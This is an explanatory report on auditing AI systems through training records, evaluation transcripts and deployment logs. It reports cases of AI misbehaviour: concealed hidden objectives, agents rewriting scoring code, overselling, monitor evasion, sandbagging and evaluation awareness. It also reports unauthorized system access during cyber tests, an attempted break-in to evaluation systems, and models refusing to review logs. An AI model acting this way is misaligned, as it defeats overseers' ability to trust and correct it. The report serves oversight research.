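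A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a stated computation, and others can check it without seeing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of an efficient form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the wholesaler trained on its 6,000 conversations once, eight at a time, it would need 750 steps, and proving them would take one to two days, which might be worthwhile for an important system. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties such proofs to rules about data, so that the proof fails if a developer includes an example the rules exclude.

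Pretraining a leading model can involve millions of steps on a very large network. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call a cryptographic proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" and instead certify how well the finished model scores on text the auditor chooses. Proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This is useful, but it verifies a test result instead of a claim about how the developer trained the model.

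Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think pretraining could become verifiable too. In their design, the developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and an independent device would record traffic between the computers during training. The developer would then have to prove randomly chosen steps. The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away and list 13 open problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. They consider both increasingly important for the most capable systems, though.

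A verified run also reveals little about the attempts before it. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher posts a full plan for a training run to a tamper-evident log, and then the researcher and an assigned verifier both train from the plan. The log keeps every posted plan and its verdict, but the researcher can privately try many other plans before posting one. An auditor could confirm that the wholesaler followed its final plan without learning that it had discarded four earlier versions of the model because they handed out refunds.

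### When the training data give the behavior away

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could use accurate training records, among other evidence, to find a model's hidden objective. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

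This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams also had the weights. There were only four teams and one model. The data were also unusually revealing, since they included documents that described the mistakes the model had learned to exploit.

A follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to investigate 56 target models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, taught in one of two ways, and was trained in one of two ways not to confess it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue.

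The results suggest that training records would be useful, although none of the tools gave the agent the training data. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behavior. It was 22.2 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. An auditor who knew how a developer had trained a model would have a better idea of which tools to use and how much to trust a failed search.

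Two of the models give more direct evidence. They praised researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When one tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they wrote users who said they worked for Anthropic, as in their training data. The agent used this clue to identify the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. An auditor with the training data could have started from the examples of such users in it.

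### When the training data show nothing

Training data can have effects that are hard to guess from the data's content. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) had AI auditors rate the risk of 13 fine-tuned models, eight harmful and five harmless, using the training data and the models before and after fine-tuning. One harmful model and one harmless model had both been trained on insecure code, but the harmless model's training data presented the code as educational. An auditor could not tell these two models apart from a provenance record that listed only "insecure code".

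Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only number sequences, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those sequences. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

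Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of neutral questions. AI classifiers could not reliably detect the traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, if a student and teacher have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. In their experiments, the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

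A developer could therefore have a complete, accurate and cryptographically proven copy of the training data and still be unable to see why a model acts as it does. The most useful record would show which teacher model generated the numbers and what instructions it had at the time, but even this would help only if someone had noticed the teacher's trait. The laboratory experiments were deliberately simple, but the result matters to any developer that trains new models on the outputs of related ones.

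*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026) tests whether an AI auditor can read a fine-tuning dataset and predict what surprising change it would cause in a model. A grader compares the prediction with the actual change. An answer of "none" counts as wrong, because all the datasets graded this way have a hidden effect. Auditors of real models can't assume there is something to find, so they would also need to know how often this method raises false alarms.

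Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training data. OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the trillions of words and word fragments used to train the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. Within seconds, it highlights long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the matching documents. This can show, for example, that a strange claim in an answer also appears on a particular web page.

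The institute's researchers caution that a matching document may not have caused the output. The model might have learned the point from a hundred paraphrases that the search does not match, and would then have written the same sentence without the document. To test for cause, someone would have to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. In the owl experiment, a word-for-word search for "owl" would have found nothing in the fine-tuning data.

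### What the wholesaler could prove

With good records, the wholesaler could support several process claims. Hashes could show that the auditor received the dataset the wholesaler approved, and that the weights now in use are the ones saved at the end of the run. Repeating some of the training, or proving each step cryptographically, could show that this dataset produced those weights. A signed approval could show that the head of sales agreed to the run. The wholesaler would have weaker evidence that no undeclared data was used, because a check that samples updates can miss a small addition.

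The records would also describe only part of the assistant's history. Another company pretrained the model, and the wholesaler may have only a public summary of that training. If that company used reinforcement learning, most of the methods above could not verify it.

Suppose the auditor reads the 6,000 conversations and finds 40 in which staff gave refunds above $200 after getting approval by phone, which the text doesn't show. The assistant may have learned to skip the approval, or to skip it only for customers who sound like the ones in those 40 conversations. Or it may follow its prompt despite those examples. The auditor can't tell which from the data alone, but now has a good reason to test requests that resemble those conversations.

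Finding nothing suspicious in the training data is weak evidence that a model behaves well, because a flawed model's data can easily look clean. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that the training data look clean for eight in ten flawed models and nine in ten sound ones. Clean data would then lower the chance of a flaw only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

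## Can evaluation datasets stand in for a ledger?

An auditor can test whether a payroll program blocks impossible timesheets without waiting for someone to submit one. The auditor invents an employee, enters a 200-hour week and sees whether the program rejects it. Similarly, an examiner evaluating an AI model makes up the transactions, decides in advance what a correct response would be, and records what the model does.

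Such a test can show how a system handles a case that has never come up, which no list of past entries can do. But an evaluation dataset lists the cases an examiner thought of trying rather than what happened in the business, which a ledger records. The wholesaler's 1,000 test requests might not include any message a customer sent.

An auditor can also learn a lot from a few dummy timesheets because a payroll program applies a written rule. If the code rejects any week of more than 168 hours, the auditor can enter 168 and 169 hours and learn nearly everything about that rule until someone changes the code. The wholesaler's assistant has no such line of code for refunds, and it may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. The examiner therefore needs many tests, and some way to predict from them how the assistant will handle the requests customers send.

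### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the wholesaler's staff expand their test to 3,000 requests and the assistant handles every one correctly. If the tests are independent, the staff can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, the same bound as for the 3,000 clean conversations from the November log. In general, the bound after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*.

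The November log was a fixed list, so the bound allowed at most 40 failures. But a popular assistant might handle 100 million requests a day. If it failed on 0.1 percent of them, it would fail 100,000 times a day and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Its developer would need about 300 million tests with no failures to lower the bound to one failure a day.

Even this bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of actual use, and test requests that people make up are not. Suppose 2 percent of real requests come with a threat of legal action, and the assistant wrongly gives in to one in five of those but never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.4 percent, four times the bound, or 400,000 failures a day at 100 million requests. If none of the tests includes a legal threat, the assistant will pass all of them, no matter how many there are.

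The tests may not be independent either. If staff made the 3,000 requests from 30 templates by changing the names and order numbers, and the assistant treats every version of a template alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests. The bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent. Developers can get closer to actual use by replaying real conversations, but their estimates can still be far off. When OpenAI used an older public collection of chats to predict failure rates, 95 percent of its predictions were within a factor of about eleven of the true rates.

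### Do the tests resemble actual use?

OpenAI built a model to run by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's existing evaluations "had not captured", according to a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It also concluded that evaluations are most useful when the mix and length of their tasks match real use.

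OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) sets out the company's general approach to alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. It treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, but notes that the tests may not resemble real use and that models may be aware of being tested. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and deployment, and has auditors look for bad behavior. A fixed test can't measure a risk that nobody had thought of when the test was written.

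Unlike payroll software, an AI model can sometimes work out from a prompt that it is being tested. It may then behave differently, just as the standards on audit evidence warn that employees may while an auditor watches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

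The 96 percent figure is high, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. A model that considered this just as often with real customers might behave the same way in both settings. To interpret the figure, an auditor would need the equivalent one for ordinary use.

An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), made a similar comparison with older models. The researchers collected records of institute staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, had another AI model simulate similar tasks, and asked several models which records came from an evaluation. On these everyday tasks the models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But they could recognize scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research. Souly and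 colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, because a high-stakes situation that rarely arises in real use is suspicious however realistic its details are. The wholesaler's tests of ordinary refund requests could therefore pass for real use more easily than a test of whether a model would sabotage its developer.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43 percent of transcripts, they found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behavior. The objection is a good one, because a model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful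 request it would otherwise grant, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also comply because it thinks nobody will get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

There is some evidence for errors in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

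Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Giving the right purpose and giving a wrong one moved its success rate in opposite directions. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would respect in real use.

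These two results may be compatible, since the sentence peralice added also hinted at the purpose of the test. An auditor can't assume that models always behave better when tested, so they can't treat a test score as a best case and have to compare each model's test results with its real use.

### Do scores mean what they seem to?

A score can also be wrong because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most cited tests of AI programming, gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs automatic checks on its fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes scores too high. Many of the checks OpenAI audited also rejected correct fixes, which makes scores too low, but not necessarily by the same amount.

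A pass or fail score doesn't reveal either problem, but the run's transcript sometimes does. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and gathered similar findings from other evaluators. In many of the cases they list, the transcript contradicts the score.

| Test | What happened | Effect on the score |
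|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Agents looked up later versions of the software in the project's history | Too high |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Agents found the answers on blogs | Too high |
| Various tasks | Agents rewrote the scoring code to report success | Too high |
| HCAST (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | The scoring software had a bug | Too low by 16 percent |
| CORE-Bench (Claude Opus 4.5) | The grader allowed too little variation in correct answers | Too low by 17 percent |

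Their most detailed example, τ-Bench Airline, resembles the wholesaler's assistant. An AI agent handles customer service for an airline while a second model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a policy document and make the right changes in a database. Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models on the 50 tasks and estimated how often each would succeed at a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8 percent.

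The researchers then looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially ones where the better models did worse. AI judges read the transcripts without seeing the grades and assessed whether the agent had acted correctly. The researchers also checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the other 25 tasks, the average score was 40.0 percent.

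The doubling implies that the models had averaged only about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks, and dropping any half of the tasks with scores that low would nearly double the average. Since the search began with tasks that models failed, the rise in the score can't prove that those tasks were faulty. The evidence for that comes from the manual checks and from an earlier study by other researchers that had found many of the same faults.

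The transcripts also showed a weakness that the corrected score hides. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that better tests could in theory remove the need to read transcripts, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut. AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A careful designer might have prevented the setup error, but probably would not have written a check for what the model did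 next. The institute also treats its counts of cheating as minimums, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases.

### Checking a score against its transcripts

Although evaluation transcripts are a poor record of how customers use a system, they can come close to a closed record of the test, one in which an auditor can tell if anything is missing. τ-Bench Airline has a public list of 50 tasks. If a developer reports a score based on five attempts at each task, there should be 250 transcripts, and an auditor who receives 247 can ask for the other three.

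The auditor can then recount the passes, vouch some of them by reading what the agent did, and trace each task on the list to a result. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends similar quality control, and uses transcripts from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check that an evaluation worked as intended. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a full record should include the agent's instructions and tools, every step it took, and what the grader saw and decided. The instructions alone can be hard to assemble because they come from the test, the software around the model and the model's developer.

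An auditor can have every transcript from one test run and still not know how many runs there were. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant fails on one request in 1,000. It has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure. If staff run the test five times with fresh requests, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 90 percent, and they could give the auditor only the transcripts from that run. Every transcript would be genuine, and the score would match them. To catch this, the auditor needs a list of all the runs, preferably one made before the results came in.

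Honest developers can lose track of runs too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

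Outsiders can do little of this checking with published scores alone. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the transcripts behind their scores, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets are at stake. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside evaluators that will work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of tests.

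## Can deployment logs stand in for a ledger?

A deployment log records real requests, unlike a set of test transcripts, so it is the AI record closest to the wholesaler's list of sales. An auditor checking whether the assistant had kept to its $200 refund limit would start there. But although a single ledger line can describe a sale, a saved conversation may not be enough to show whether the assistant did something wrong, or what it was.

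### What an entry needs to hold

Suppose a log shows that a customer asked for a $300 refund and the assistant granted it. The assistant may have ignored the refund limit in its prompt, an employee may have removed the limit beforehand, or the approval system may have returned "approved" by mistake. The customer's message and the assistant's reply would look the same in each case.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need a record of each component's inputs and outputs to find the cause of such an incident. This includes the filters and the software that connects the model to its tools. One of their examples is a support agent that looks up a customer's past orders. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent sometimes gets no order history and gives generic advice. An investigator with only the conversation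 would see the poor advice but not the failed lookup, which appears in the tool's reply.

If the wholesaler rents its model from a developer and runs the rest of the assistant itself, several parties each hold part of the information for a single entry.

| Part of the entry | What it shows | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights produced the answer | Developer; the wholesaler if it saved the version name |
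| System prompt (standing instructions) | Whether the $200 limit was in force | Wholesaler |
| Settings, such as the amount of randomness and the filters | How the software chose and screened the words | Split between the two |
| Input | What the customer wrote, including earlier messages | Wholesaler; developer for a limited time |
| Retrieved material | What the model read before answering | Wholesaler, or the owner of the source |
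| Tool calls and results | What the assistant did, and what came back | Wholesaler; the payment company for refunds |
| Written reasoning | How the model described its own plan | Developer, which may not pass it on |
| Output | What the customer read | Wholesaler; the customer, perhaps as a screenshot |
| Time and identifiers | How to match all of the above | Each party, on its own clock |

The first two rows matter because either can change overnight. Ezell and colleagues recall that in April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up a political topic in unrelated conversations. An auditor who read an old transcript from either chatbot and then tested today's version would be testing a different system from the one that produced the transcript.

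Some information may not appear in any company's log. If an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy the week before. Users also know best which accounts they let the agent use. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers invite users to volunteer such details, as software companies already do when a program crashes.

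One advantage of divided custody is that both companies can record a customer's message when the wholesaler sends it to the developer's servers. An auditor could compare the two logs to test whether the records are complete, which the wholesaler's log alone cannot show. The comparison would also reveal an altered conversation, which a bill from the developer would not. This works only if both companies still have their logs when the auditor arrives.

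### The bank's missing records

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank fine-tunes another company's model on old customer service conversations and its own mortgage policies. It connects the model to a catalog of current rates and eligibility rules, then releases the assistant to some of its web and mobile users. Human loan officers still make the lending decisions.

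Months after a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer, a loan officer passes on a complaint. The customer followed the recommendation, but the bank's underwriters said the mortgage was unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The bank wants to know whether the assistant was working as intended. To find out, it needs to know which version was serving the customer's channel that day, which prompt template and settings it used, and which users the release covered. It also needs to know whether anyone had made an emergency fix, and who authorized it.

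Even with a perfect copy of the conversation, the bank might not know which system had taken part in it. Ojewale and colleagues report that many organizations would have to piece this together from experiment-tracking software, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

If a log omitted retrieved material, an auditor would also be unable to tell whether the model misread a correct eligibility rule in the catalog or accurately repeated an outdated one. The bank would have to fix the model in the first case and the catalog in the second. Looking at the catalog today won't show which happened if someone has updated it since. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even their proposed life-cycle log can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

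### Conversations nobody keeps

The bank's complaint arrives months after the conversation, and the model's developer may have deleted its copy by then. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removed business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and removed ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days of users deleting them, unless the law required it to keep them.

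Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI never logs their inputs or outputs. If the bank had one, its own log would be the only record of what customers asked, so an auditor would have nothing to compare it with.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires them. That helps only when someone notices the problem in time, and nobody at the imaginary bank did. The bank would benefit more from their other recommendation, which is to keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, such as when an agent helps people make financial decisions or buys things through their accounts. They accept that some customers will have zero-retention agreements but suggest strict rules on who can get one.

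Companies also have good reasons to delete conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and European data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A sales ledger raises this problem far less often, because an entry like "12 from customer 804 on November 3" reveals little about anyone. Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing users' names with anonymous identifiers and including only redacted logs in incident reports, with fuller logs available to investigators. But redaction can remove details that an investigator needs.

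Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no log of how the models are used. If the wholesaler ran such a model on its own server, it could keep an excellent log, but the developer would receive none of it. The developer can therefore make well-supported historical claims about a service it hosts, but not about everything the model has done.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

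In a New York copyright case, people who distrust a developer have needed its logs as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of news articles to build AI systems, and other publishers have since joined the suit, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). One dispute is over how often ChatGPT has reproduced the publishers' articles for its users. Because this concerns past behavior, ChatGPT's logs are the obvious place to check.

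In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make OpenAI preserve all of its output logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's later answers did not satisfy her. On May 13, her *Order* (Wang, 2025) required the company to preserve and set aside all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

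The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organizations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

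According to OpenAI, the order did not cover its Enterprise and Edu products, and there was nothing to preserve for zero-retention customers. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended the duty to preserve new data on September 26, 2025, although OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already set aside.

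The parties also fought over how many conversations the publishers could examine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the Times' first demand at 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI prepared the sample but proposed to search it for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing it all over. In December, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing this many was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

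The courts rejected the search, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. An auditor would have objected for the same reason, because a search finds only what the searcher thought to look for, and nobody can check what it missed without the other conversations. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce the full sample with identities removed, and found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

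The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. In a motion for sanctions on July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that it kept deleting conversations after Wang's order, so that over a million chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI produced it. OpenAI replaced these and another 731,402 that it lost to what it called a processing error. The publishers believe the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

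The first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, had over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. In August, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also described the disputed conduct as routine in heavily contested cases, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

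In October, OpenAI used the sample in its own defense. Its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million. If the chats were a random sample and the expert found every match, the true rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. Even at 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim outputs.

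The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to have changed this figure much. Even if those roughly one million deleted conversations had contained verbatim outputs at ten times the usual rate, the original sample would have had about 35 matches instead of 24. Conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many contained copied articles. If Stein's inference is right, people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were more likely to delete their chats. The estimate also covers only word-for-word copying. The publishers are concerned too with answers that draw on articles ChatGPT has just fetched, and these may repeat the content in different words.

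### What the EU's AI Act will require

The law could fix some of these gaps in advance. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article leaves the contents of an entry largely open, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Logs for those systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

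Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation requires.

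Under the 2026 amendment, the duties apply from December 2, 2027, to systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. The wholesaler's refund assistant would probably never count as high-risk. BankGPT might, if estimating what customers can afford amounts to assessing their creditworthiness, but a chatbot that only explained mortgage products probably would not.

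Six months of logs would be clearly better than 30 days. But Article 12 does not explicitly require a company to save the text of a conversation or the catalog page a model read. The bank could perhaps comply with the Act and still be unable to explain the bad mortgage advice.

### Reading a million transcripts

If the wholesaler's log stores the amount and approval number of each refund, a database query can find every recorded breach of the $200 limit. Finding misleading advice requires reading the conversations, and a person can't read 40,000 of them a month. METR, the outside evaluation group, used AI reviewers to investigate over a thousand very long transcripts, and most large audits will probably need them too.

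*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to review 8,600 real sessions in which people had an agent write software. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from staff at Transluce, Zhang's organization and one of the evaluators working with OpenAI. The judge looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks on its work without permission. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert.

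Zhang had an AI model write detailed scoring rules from a short description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts, then reviewed the rules and rewrote them by hand where needed. A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
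| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In the second column, the judge flagged about 0.1 percent of Transluce's sessions, so it wrongly flagged at most that share. If it wrongly flagged a similar share of SWE-chat sessions, most of its flags there were correct, though the two groups of sessions may differ in ways that affect its accuracy. The difference between the columns also shows how much the flag rate depends on whose sessions are in the log. Zhang warns against using the results to compare AI models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

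Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured the errors of AI reviewers. They asked several AI models to find misbehavior in agent transcripts that METR had already labeled with the help of human reviewers. The misbehavior included reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass.

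A reviewer can catch more misbehavior by flagging more transcripts, but it will also raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson compared the reviewer models at the same false-positive rate, with each wrongly flagging 5 percent of the acceptable transcripts. At that rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real use, because researchers produced most of those cases by telling models to underperform and then removing traces of the instructions from the models' reasoning. Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs at all.

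A false-positive rate of 5 percent sounds low, but it has a large effect when misbehavior is rare. If 1,000 transcripts in a million are bad and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them, the results look like this:

| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 63 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 8,500 hours to find 800 bad transcripts, and would still miss the other 200. Requiring a second reviewer to agree with each flag would cut the false alarms to about 2,500 if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but they would catch only 640 of the bad transcripts. AI models may make similar mistakes, though, in which case the second reviewer would remove fewer false alarms.

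Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case. An estimate can tolerate mistakes in individual transcripts if their overall rates are known. If a reviewer flags a share *f* of all transcripts, catches a share *s* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the acceptable ones, the share that is really bad is

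*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

In the example, this gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.001, the correct answer, even though the reviewer was wrong about more than 50,000 transcripts. However, when misbehavior is this rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the auditor believed that the rate was 4.9 percent when it was really 5, the estimate would more than double, to 0.0023. When one transcript in ten is bad, the same mistake raises the estimate only from 10 to about 10.1 percent.

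For rare behavior, it would be safer to have people check a random sample of the flagged transcripts. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 32 bad ones. Scaling that up to all the flags and adjusting for the 20 percent of bad transcripts that the reviewer misses would give an estimate of roughly 650 to 1,350 bad transcripts in the million. The estimate still depends on the reviewer catching 80 percent of bad transcripts, which is hard to confirm from the log because only about one in 4,700 unflagged transcripts is bad. A person could well read 2,000 of them and find none.

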